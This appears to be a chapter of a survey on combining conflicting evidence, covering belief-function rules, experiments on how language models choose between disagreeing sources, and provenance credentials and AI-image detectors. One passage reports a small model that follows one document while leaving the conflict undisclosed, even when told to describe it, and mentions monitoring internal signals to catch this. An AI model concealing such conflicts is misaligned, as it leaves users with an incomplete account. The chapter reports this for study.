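To apply any rule in this section, you need to know how reliable the sources are and how much they depend on each other. The four reports about the bridge contain neither fact. Some neural methods learn reliability from labelled examples, as the router does. For example, *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to set the discount for each view. *Trusted Unified Feature-Neighborhood Dynamics for Multi-View Classification* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) instead combines only views that are similar enough. In the bridge example, a rule like that could exclude the fourth site, the most reliable of the four, because it disagrees with the rest.

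Li and colleagues set each source's weight directly from its record. They group past cases by type and find those in which the combined answer was wrong. Sources that contributed to the mistake lose weight for that type of case, and the source that counted most against it gains weight. On 16 datasets, with decision trees as the sources, removing this step lowered AUC by 5.0%, more than removing any other part of the method.

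A short record gives only a rough estimate of a source's reliability. Suppose the fourth news site's 95% reliability is based on 20 checked reports, 19 of which were right. The 95% confidence interval for its true reliability runs from 75% to 99.9%. Across that range, the probability that the bridge is open falls from 95% to 8%, even if all four sites are independent.

A combination rule can also account for dependence between sources. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule by replacing the product m₁(X) m₂(Y) with a joint mass for each pair of sets. Suppose two sites each put 0.8 on A and leave 0.2 undecided. If they are independent, their combined belief in A is 0.96. If one copies the other, the joint mass is 0.8 on "both support A" and 0.2 on "both undecided", so the belief stays at 0.8. The rule gives the right answer in both cases, but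 the user has to supply the joint mass.

Shared mistakes are the best clue that one source has copied another. Two independent sites that are each right 80% of the time will both be wrong in about 4 of 100 checked cases, compared with about 20 for a site and its copy. Shared right answers are a weaker clue, since both sites will be right in about 64 cases if they are independent and about 80 if one is a copy.

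Even a long record describes only what the sites usually do. Three sites that normally do their own reporting may all have used the same agency story on the day the bridge closed. To detect this, a classifier needs information about where these particular reports came from, which is the subject of "Can provenance records anchor a decision?". A language model given four web pages about the bridge usually has neither the sites' records nor the origin of their stories. "What do language models do when their sources disagree?" covers how it chooses between the pages.

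## What do language models do when their sources disagree?

A language model that reads four web pages about a bridge generates an answer from their text without applying any of the combination rules described in the previous section. Many features of the text could influence that answer, such as the site names, the dates, the page order, a table of figures or a sentence that appears three times. To find out which features matter, researchers change one, hold the rest fixed and check whether the answer changes. They usually invent the facts so that the model can't answer from what it learned in training.

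Most of the models in these experiments are old, small or both. One study includes a model from OpenAI's GPT-6 generation, but none includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The results for small models show which kinds of failure are possible, but the best current models may fail much less often.

### Which sources models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, built 7,440 conflicts about fictional people, buildings, companies and other things. Each conflict consists of two tables that differ in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model has to choose between the two versions. Schuster and colleagues first measured the probability of answer A with no sources named. They then attributed each table to a source and calculated

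source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model's probability of choosing answer A rises from 50% to 70% when table A is labeled with a government agency's name and table B with a private person's. The model's preference for the agency is then 20 percentage points. Subtracting the initial 50% removes any tendency to choose a particular answer regardless of its source. Every conflict also appeared in both orders to balance out the effect of position.

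The 13 open models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, all of which now have successors. All 13 favoured a fact with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users, and government agencies came first in the combined ranking. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

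This ranking is a reasonable default. A civil registry is more likely than a stranger to have someone's correct date of birth. But an eyewitness may be the better source on a police shooting. Schuster and colleagues point out that outside interests can capture institutions and that no ranking suits every context. Follower counts are a weaker reason to believe someone, because popular accounts can be wrong. The sources in the experiment had no track record that a model could check, but when a source does have one, it should count for more than the type of source.

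Asking a model which source it finds more credible doesn't reliably show which one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 of them, the stated preference favoured the same source as the model's behaviour, but more strongly. In another 38, it favoured the other source.

### When a weak source repeats itself

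Repeating a claim can reverse a model's ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government agency against social media users and varied how the users' claim appeared. The results table gives the average size of the change in source preference, relative to a baseline in which each side supplied one table.

| Support for the social media claim | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
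| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

Two users provide more evidence than one user who posts the same thing twice, since a copied report adds nothing (see "How should conflicting evidence be combined?"). But the models responded mostly to how often the text appeared. Adding a second user's name to a single copy of the table had little effect, and the models kept favouring the government. Adding a second copy of the table from the same user made all 13 models favour the social media claim.

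Adding an instruction to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B. They kept a frozen copy of it as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

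where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student close to the model's original preferences. The second trains it to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher answers the same prompt without the repetition. The training prompts attributed facts to newspapers and private persons, and the tests used government agencies and social media users, which the student had not met in training. The tested version also had an instruction to consider credibility.

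| Measure, in points | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no named source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Change when the unattributed claim appears twice | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Change when the social media claim appears twice | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The largest reduction in repetition bias was 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, but the model's preference for the government over an unnamed source also fell by more than a quarter. In both comparisons, the remaining effect of repetition is smaller than the preference for the government, so a second copy should no longer reverse the average ranking.

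The remedy may also have a drawback that the table doesn't show. The student learns to disregard a second identical table, but two tables from different users can corroborate each other. After training, the student treated two users who each had a table more like two users who shared one. Deleting duplicates would also have worked in this experiment, but copies on the web are often reworded.

### Recognising the better source and following it

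A model can identify which source has the better track record without using that record when sources disagree. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested this in *What Counts as Evidence?* with 13 models and 500 invented scenarios. In one scenario, a trusted record gives a binder's location at 10:00. Two observers later make conflicting reports, and the model has to choose which location the evidence better supports at 14:00. Checks of eight earlier reports from each observer found that one was right seven times and the other four times.

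The main test swaps the two track records and leaves everything else unchanged:

swap effect = P(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's source has the better record)

A model that always follows the better record scores 100 points, and a model whose choices never change scores 0. In a separate request, the model has to say which observer had the better record. The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Its last column shows how choices change when the reports come from separate original observations instead of a shared one.

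| Model | Identifies the better record | Swap effect | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All six models almost always identified the better record, but they differed in how often this changed their answers. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, never changed its answer, while GPT-6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the study, always did.

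If the two reports were the only evidence, a model should believe the observer with the better track record. An observer who is right half the time provides no information about a choice between two answers, while one who is right seven times in eight gives odds of seven to one. But the model also has a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00. If there is a 90% chance that nobody has moved it since, the odds are nine to one in favour of that location, and even the better observer's report of a move should not outweigh them. The reports in this test also lacked part of the binder's identifying code, which weakens them further. A model could therefore have a sound reason to keep its answer, and Zhang and colleagues did not mark either answer as correct.

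The test records only the final choice, so a model whose confidence falls from 95% to 55% after the swap still scores 0. The Qwen models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, while the commercial models ran with their providers' own settings. Some of the difference between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may come from these settings.

### Whether models count reports or observations

In a simpler test, GPT-6 Sol did respond to whether sources were independent, although it appears to ignore this in the table. Two speakers make the same report, and the only change is whether they rely on one original observation or two. This changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 27.0 and GPT-5.4's by 75.0.

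The experiment behind the table also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the reports. Track records alone changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points, so there were few scenarios in which independence could change the answer. When a model must choose one answer, a cue that another cue outweighs has no visible effect, even if the model gives it some weight. Low scores in such tests therefore need a second test in which the other cues are equal.

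Zhang and colleagues also measured what happens when one speaker repeats a report, which should not change a model's choices. Choices moved by only 2.7 points in GPT-5.4 and −2.7 in Grok 4.3, but by 17.3 in Claude Opus 4.7 and −23.0 in GPT-6 Sol. The signs suggest that repetition made Claude more likely to accept the claim and GPT-6 Sol less likely. Distrust might make sense if repetition signals an attempt to persuade, but repeating a report does not make it less accurate. The strong pull of repeated text that Schuster and colleagues found in older models is not universal, though some recent models still respond to repetition.

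### Stating a rule for weighing evidence

A model that doesn't use a source's track record can start to use it if the prompt presents it differently. Zhang and colleagues reran all 500 scenarios with three Qwen models, adding text just before the final question. One version restated the relevant facts in prose, another organised them by source, and a third added a general rule to the organised facts. The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, the time of the events and whether the reports were independent, without counting repeated reports of the same evidence as independent corroboration or letting the order of the text decide the matter. The table gives the swap effect in points.

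| Text before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and the rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule raised the swap effect by 39.2 points in one 27-billion-parameter model and 47.2 in the other. Organising the facts made little difference by itself. The added text contained no new evidence, so it is hard to explain these two models' original answers by saying they had reasoned that the binder probably hadn't moved.

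The smallest model never began to follow track records, but the rule did make it more sensitive to independence. In the simpler test with two speakers, that effect rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points. One side effect was in Qwen3.5-27B, where the rule reduced the influence of event times from 82.3 to 70.5 points, still above the original 52.0.

Adding such a rule to a prompt takes almost no effort. However, the rule names the same cues that the test measures, so the result shows that the larger models can follow an instruction to use them, not that their answers would be more accurate on real evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not try the rule on Qwen3.8-27B or on any commercial model.

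### Dates and the order of the text

A newer report deserves more weight when the facts may have changed, such as when a bridge closes. A report's position on the page normally has no bearing on whether it is true. To separate the effects of time and position, Zhang and colleagues varied whether a report described 8:00 or noon, which fall before and after the trusted record at 10:00, and independently varied which report came first in the text. In the table, a negative order effect means a claim gained from appearing second.

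| Model | Effect of event time | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8 | −0.2 |

The effect of text order shrank with each newer version of Qwen and fell almost to zero between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol. Grok 4.3 and Kimi-K2.6 also had small order effects, of 5.7 and 1.0 points. Strong order effects therefore seem mainly a problem in older and smaller models. The use of track records showed no such trend across Qwen versions, where the swap effect was 0.7, 4.0 and 0.0 points.

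Adding text to a prompt can reduce order effects even when the text is irrelevant. In the two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models tested with added text, irrelevant text cut the average effect from 41.8 to 16.0 points in one and from 26.7 to 11.7 in the other. It raised the effect in the 9-billion-parameter model. A developer who sees an improvement after adding a warning about text order would need to compare the warning with irrelevant text before crediting the warning.

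### Words, numbers and forecasts

Conflicting sources can also be in different formats, as when a nurse's note describes a patient as stable and the monitor shows otherwise. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) studied seven open models. These had only 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier systems. Each model read a series of risk values between 0 and 1, one per minute, and a written summary that contradicted them, then predicted whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. The researchers built every case so that exactly one source pointed to the right answer.

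When nothing else distinguished the sources, the Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama 3 and Mistral leaned towards the text, and Gemma 2 was the most balanced. Neither format is inherently more truthful, so there is no general reason to always prefer one. But Llama and Mistral were slightly worse at reading the numbers without the text, and relying on words makes some sense for a model that often misreads numbers.

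The models followed the more recent source fairly consistently, which makes sense for a risk that changes by the minute. They gave less weight to signs that a source was unreliable. To make a source unreliable, Carletti and colleagues deleted half its numbers or added a note that the summary came from partly corrupted data.

The note is a good reason to doubt a summary, but missing numbers don't make the remaining ones wrong. In one example, the remaining values fall from 0.36 to 0.16, while the undamaged summary describes a risk that ended high. The benchmark counts "high" as the right answer, but a careful person might well trust the remaining values. The weaker response to reliability is therefore partly due to how the researchers represented reliability.

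Forecasts caused the largest failures. In these cases, the model read either the numbers or the summary, plus a forecast from an external tool that had analysed the same observations. The forecast was always on the wrong side of 0.5. When it came last, Qwen3 and Gemma often had an accuracy near zero, although they were almost always right without it. Llama and Mistral relied on it much less.

Following the tool was clearly a mistake here. The values typically changed by 0.1 or less from one minute to the next, and the value to predict was always at least 0.35 away from the threshold. A series that ends near 0.1 almost rules out a next value of 0.76, and the tool had no extra information. On a harder series, a model would often be right to follow a forecasting tool with a good record. The tool was never right in this experiment, so the results can't show whether the models defer to tools too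 much overall.

### Figures that cannot be right

Unlike a source's name or date, an error in its reasoning is something a model can find by checking the content. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models do so when several sources disagree. Six models read a workplace discussion among four sources and gave one estimate, for example of the share of customers that a company keeps. The main comparison covers discussions in which one source dissents from the rest. Its influence is

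pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the others average 80% and the dissenter says 50%, an estimate of 65% is halfway between them, so the pull is 0.5. Pradhan and Goley had the dissenter either make a bare claim or also describe a sound method, with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible ones.

One impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. A sample of that size should give an interval of about 1.7 percentage points on each side (1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400)), almost 60 times wider than the one stated.

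When the models reviewed the dissenter's claim alone, they identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. Five also noticed an implausibly high correlation in disease data 75% to 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. The models noticed that a p-value was too small for the number of regions in a marketing experiment only 0% to 23% of the time. These figures count only reviews that named the specific flaw, because the models also criticised every valid claim.

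In the group discussion, the impossible statistics added about 74% as much pull as valid ones. For example, if a description of the method gives a pull of 0.40 and valid statistics raise it to 0.60, impossible statistics raise it to about 0.55. They should not raise it at all, and could reasonably lower it, because they suggest error or fabrication. It is reasonable to give weight to a sound method only if the reported results are consistent with it.

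The models' written reasoning shows that they sometimes noticed the problem. Five of them questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of discussions, and when they did, they still endorsed the source about half to three-quarters of the time. (OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's full reasoning.)

Pradhan and Goley then tried prompts that asked for checks. A general request to think critically made little difference. The most specific prompt was a checklist of the exact flaws, which a real user could write only if they already knew them. The table shows how strongly each kind of statistic influenced the models.

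| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

They conclude that the prompts produce general suspicion, because the models that gave impossible statistics much less weight also gave valid ones less. That is true, but the table also shows that the checklist helped some models distinguish the two. It widened the gap in weight between valid and impossible statistics from 0.01 to 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, which gave valid statistics only slightly less weight than before. OLMo and Qwen gave both kinds more weight with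 the checklist.

None of the six models is from the latest generation, so newer ones may do better. Developers could also have a model review each source separately before combining them, since the impossible interval was easy to detect that way. They would have to ask the model to identify a specific error, because a model that criticises every source doesn't help in choosing between them.

### The model's own answer as another source

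A model often has a tentative answer before it reads any evidence, and that answer also affects which source it follows. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the combination with a formula. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y without the evidence and p(y) the probability afterwards. Then

p(y) ∝ q(y)^w × exp(φ(y))

The exponent w is the weight of the prior answer, and φ is the weight of the evidence. φ is zero for every answer except the one the evidence proposes. For a model that follows Bayes' theorem, w is 1. Kawada and Kellis measured w from 0.20 to 0.65 for nine models on arithmetic problems, so by this standard the models gave their prior answers too little weight.

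For example, a model working out 4 × 28 + 15 might initially give the correct answer, 127, a probability of 90% and 137 a probability of 10%. A calculator that is right five times in six then reports 137. If these are the only two possible answers, the report multiplies the odds of 137 by 5. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds rise from 1/9 to 5/9, a probability of 36%, so the model should keep its answer. With w at 0.4, the initial odds of 137 become (1/9)^0.4, or about 1/2.4. The report then raises the probability of 137 to 67%, and the model switches to the wrong answer.

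A weight below 1 is appropriate if the model's initial answers are overconfident, because it softens their probabilities. Raising probabilities to the power w has the same effect as temperature scaling with T = 1/w, so a w of 0.4 is equivalent to a T of 2.5.

The formula can also describe all the other experiments. A government agency's name, a good track record or a confident forecast can raise φ for the answer it supports. The same φ will change an unsure model's choice but not a confident model's. A wrong answer is also more persuasive if the model already rates it as plausible, so a tool that shares the model's typical mistakes is especially dangerous. The same evidence can help one model and harm another. If a tool is right 80% of the time, a model that is right 60% of the time gains accuracy by always deferring to it, while a model that is right 95% of the time loses 15 percentage points.

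Kawada and Kellis tested 12 models in eight fields and found that a model's ability to check an answer often had no effect on whether it used that answer. On problems with logical constraints, models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Two other research groups found the same gap between judging evidence and applying that judgment, one with track records in Qwen3.8-27B and the other with impossible intervals in Pradhan and Goley's discussions. GPT-6 Sol's complete reversal in the swap test shows that the gap is not inevitable, at least for simple track records.

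### Do models say that the sources disagree?

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, a model can decline to answer or tell the user about the conflict. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is always the right choice when the two tables are equally plausible and no sources are named. Nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less, and seven of those gave it less than 3%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, 59.4%. Naming the sources gives a model some grounds for choosing between the tables, so models should have abstained less often, but in most of them abstention hardly changed.

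Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, studied free-text answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, one of the smallest models in any of these experiments. They gave it 1,500 questions, each with two documents that supported different answers. Even when it was instructed to describe any disagreement, only 35.3% of its answers mentioned the conflict, and 22.4% mentioned it and left it unresolved. Without that instruction, 10.9% of its answers mentioned the conflict.

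Assefa and Cho also found separate internal signals for choosing a document and for disclosing the conflict. One pattern of activity almost perfectly predicted which document the answer would follow. Strengthening this pattern raised the share of answers based on the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and reversing it lowered the share to 32.2%. Another pattern, in a later layer, was linked to disclosure. Adjusting the model's internal activity got it to mention the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where it had ignored the instruction. A monitor could in principle use such signals to detect when a model has followed one document without mentioning the conflict, but the disclosure results come from one tiny model, and larger ones may work differently.

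Longer answers need a different measure, because a report can acknowledge one disagreement and hide another. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split each answer into single claims, and a language model then labels every source document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. There are two scores:

ConflictScore-Count = share of claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document

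ConflictScore-Ratio = average over claims of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

If three sites report that a bridge is open and one reports that it is closed, the claim "the bridge is open" counts as conflicting, with a ratio of 1/4. The claim "reports differ on whether the bridge is open" does not count as conflicting, because each site supports part of it, and partial support counts as support.

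Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B write three-paragraph reports on 100 contested subjects. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were supported by one source but conflicted with at least one other. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts hardly changed this share, which fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4-Mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

These percentages overstate how often the reports hid a disagreement. A sentence such as "one site reports that the bridge is open, while another reports that it is closed" is balanced, but the method may split it into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicting. Instructions to attribute every statement encourage such sentences, which may explain why the score didn't improve. The method also treats all documents as equally reliable, so a conspiracy site can make a well-established claim count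 as contested.

The score was more useful as feedback. Liu and colleagues had four models answer questions about common misconceptions using web pages, then showed each model the conflicts in its first answer and let it answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved most, from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% under a prompt that asked for careful use of evidence. Among the questions with a detected conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Some of this gain may come from the second attempt itself, because the comparison did not include a second attempt without the feedback.

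The feedback can also push a model towards the claim that most of the documents repeat. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing it was illegal too.

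## Can provenance records anchor a decision?

The content of a web page often doesn't show whether the news agency named on it wrote it, or whether its photograph came from a camera or an image generator. A provenance record is information about a file's origin and later changes, in a form that software can check. The three main kinds are signed metadata, invisible watermarks and fingerprints. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Microsoft, compares them. Microsoft helped found the main standard for signed metadata.

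### Three kinds of record

That standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and the public name for its records is Content Credentials. When a camera or an image generator makes a file, its software lists statements about the file, such as the time, the device, the edits and any use of AI. It also computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that comes out different if even one pixel changes. It puts the statements and the hash into a manifest, signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches it to the file, with a certificate that names the key's owner. Anyone who receives the file can then check that

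- the signature fits the manifest, so nobody has altered the statements;
- the certificate belongs to someone on a list of trusted signers;
- a fresh hash of the content equals the one in the manifest, so nobody has altered the content.

If all three checks succeed, the named signer signed this file and it has not changed since. If the manifest gives the time as 14:00 on Tuesday, the checks establish only that the signer stated this. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. A camera signs a photograph of a staged scene in the same way as any other photograph.

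An encoder adds an invisible watermark by slightly changing the pixels or sound in a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a matching decoder reads the pattern later. The pattern usually contains a reference number that leads to a fuller record in a database. Because the pattern is part of the content, a robust watermark can survive a screenshot or compression that would destroy attached metadata. Google's SynthID, for example, works on text, images and audio, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). A detected watermark indicates that the content passed through a system that uses it, but somebody may have edited the content afterwards.

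Fingerprinting software computes a short code, called a soft hash, from a coarse version of a picture and stores the code in a database, leaving the file unchanged. To check another file, it computes that file's code and looks for a close match. Minor edits barely change the code, so the method can find altered copies. A match shows only that the file resembles one already recorded. Since different pictures can produce the same code, Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches.

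### What a credential is worth as evidence

Suppose that 5% of authentic photographs and 0.1% of fakes carry a valid credential naming a camera as their origin. Under the odds rule from "How should conflicting evidence be combined?", the presence of a credential multiplies the odds of authenticity by 5/0.1, or 50, which raises an even chance of authenticity to 98%. If the credential is absent, the multiplier is 95/99.9, or 0.95, and the even chance falls only to 49%.

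In the next table, the share of fakes with a credential stays at 0.1% while adoption among authentic photographs rises. Half of all pictures are authentic.

| Authentic photographs with a credential | Chance of authenticity if present | Chance of authenticity if absent | Share of all pictures with a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.0% | 48.7% | 3% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 33.4% | 25% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 4.8% | 48% |

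Wider adoption of provenance credentials mainly changes what a missing one means. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as evidence when it is present and "silent when absent". That is nearly correct at 5% adoption, but at 95% a missing credential would be strong evidence of a fake.

Adoption here means the share of authentic photographs that still have their credential when the classifier receives them. If 95% of these photographs start with a credential but websites remove 90% of credentials, only 9.5% arrive with one. A missing credential then lowers the probability that a photograph is authentic only from 50% to 48%.

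How much a credential helps to show that a picture is authentic depends mostly on the share of fakes that have one. If that share rises from 0.1% to 1% while adoption among authentic pictures stays at 5%, finding a credential raises a 50% probability of authenticity to 83% instead of 98%. If the share reached 5%, a credential would not change the probability at all. The result also depends on the starting probability. If only one picture in ten is authentic, a credential raises the probability to 85%, even when only 0.1% of fakes have one.

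### Judging a picture by its content

A detector of AI-generated media is a classifier that looks for signs of generation in the content itself. It needs no provenance record, so it can classify any file, including the output of open-source generators that add no marks. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors might be about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool them.

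Accuracy is much lower on pictures that have circulated online. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images they collected from news reports, fact-checks and social media posts, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. One of the AI-edited images was a photograph from which someone had removed two parked vehicles, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

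| Type of system | Number tested | AI images caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Language models specialised in forensics | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose language models | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

All ten visual detectors did worse here than on eight older benchmarks. One averaged 95.0% on the older tests and scored 60.6% on this one. The systems also shared many errors. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the systems accepted the image as real, so a vote among detectors would not catch those errors.

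The best system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified 60.0% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the genuine photographs, for a balanced accuracy of 79.2%. General-purpose models can use world knowledge as well as the image itself. Moonshot's Kimi K3 correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived that wildfire. Such knowledge is less likely to help on the first day of a new event.

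When Gemini classifies a picture as AI-made, the odds that it is AI-made rise by a factor of 38 (60.0/1.57), which turns a 50% chance into 97%. When it classifies a picture as real, the chance that the picture is real rises from 50% to 71%. Gemini therefore provides some evidence about every picture, whereas the credential in the example with 5% adoption provides almost none about 97% of them.

False alarms become a problem when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are AI-made. At Gemini's rates, it would flag 60 of them and about 155 genuine photographs, so 72% of the flagged pictures would be genuine. Detectors also can't help when a genuine picture is shared with a false story. Yu and colleagues left out real photographs shared with a false date, because these contain nothing artificial. A signed record of when the photograph was taken could expose the false date.

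### Compressed, cropped and re-recorded files

Many detectors depend on fine patterns in the pixels, and ordinary handling removes those patterns. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five detectors and misclassified 106 of 2,000 images. Those images were more heavily compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel compared with 0.36 for the rest. *Déjà VAE* (2026) tested detectors that look for traces of an autoencoder, the part of many image generators that produces the final pixels. Resizing a picture and saving it once as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered the trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points.

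*Simplicity Prevails* (2026) tested detectors on pictures that had gone through social media and on others that people had recaptured from screens or prints. Two specialised detectors, SAFE and NPR, caught fewer than 1% of the fakes. A simple classifier on top of MetaCLIP 2, a general vision model, was about 72% accurate in both conditions.

Newer methods can resist such damage better. The method in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) kept an average AUC of about 96% after both the real and the generated pictures had been re-posted three times. But AUC measures how well a detector ranks pictures, and a fixed threshold can fail even when the ranking is good. Before correction, compression to the WebP format raised the scores of real pictures by 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold originally flags 5% of real pictures, a rise of 0.9 standard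 deviations makes it flag 23%.

The method corrects for this by measuring the change on genuine images and subtracting it from every score. That reduced the shift for genuine images to 0.2 standard deviations or less. But the scores of generated images had hardly changed under WebP, so the subtraction lowered them by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, and a fixed threshold would miss more of them.

Yu and colleagues tested 126 of the AI images both as original posts and cropped to the disputed picture. Cropping raised the share that AIDE, a visual detector, caught from 11.9% to 34.9%, but lowered it from 77.8% to 60.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 61.9% to 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The posts often contained captions or visible watermarks, which language models can read, so these models were in effect using informal provenance information. Relying on a caption is sensible when it says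 the picture is AI-made, but anyone can write a caption, and it has no signature to check.

### The combinations Microsoft found dependable

Compression and cropping also affect provenance records, and Young and colleagues looked for combinations of records that would still support a firm conclusion. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure online service creates the file, signs its manifest, and adds a watermark and a fingerprint that both lead to a stored copy of the manifest. They then listed the possible results of a later check. The manifest could be valid, mismatched or missing, and the watermark and fingerprint each had five possible results.

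Of the 60 combinations they identified, 20 gave high confidence, all by one of two routes:

- the manifest is still attached and passes every check;
- a valid watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

Both routes depend on the exact hash. A watermark without that hash can't show that the content is unchanged, and Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints can't provide high confidence. They still consider fingerprints useful to investigators in high-risk cases, where a person can compare the files.

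The second route needs an exact match, so it works only when a file has lost its metadata but its content is intact. If a website shrinks or recompresses the picture, the watermark may survive and lead to the right manifest, but the hash will not match. The software then can't distinguish harmless compression from an edit that changed the meaning. So the most common form of degradation turns a high-confidence result into a low-confidence one, even if nobody meant to deceive.

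Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding a new manifest when they alter an upload. A platform could check the original credential before compressing the file, then sign a statement of what it did. The user would have to trust both the platform and the first signer, but the chain of signed records would remain unbroken.

They also recommend considering public tools that display only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators. As in selective classification, such tools would give fewer answers in order to make fewer errors. They acknowledge that authentic pictures may then lose credibility if they cannot be verified.

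### When signals mislead

Provenance signals can make authentic content look synthetic, or the reverse. The first can happen even when the record is accurate. A photo app can apply an AI touch-up without its user realising it used AI. If a website then reduces the record to the label "AI", viewers may dismiss a photo of a real event even though the software only smoothed the sky. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edits are and, if possible, a small version of the original, so that people can judge whether the change matters.

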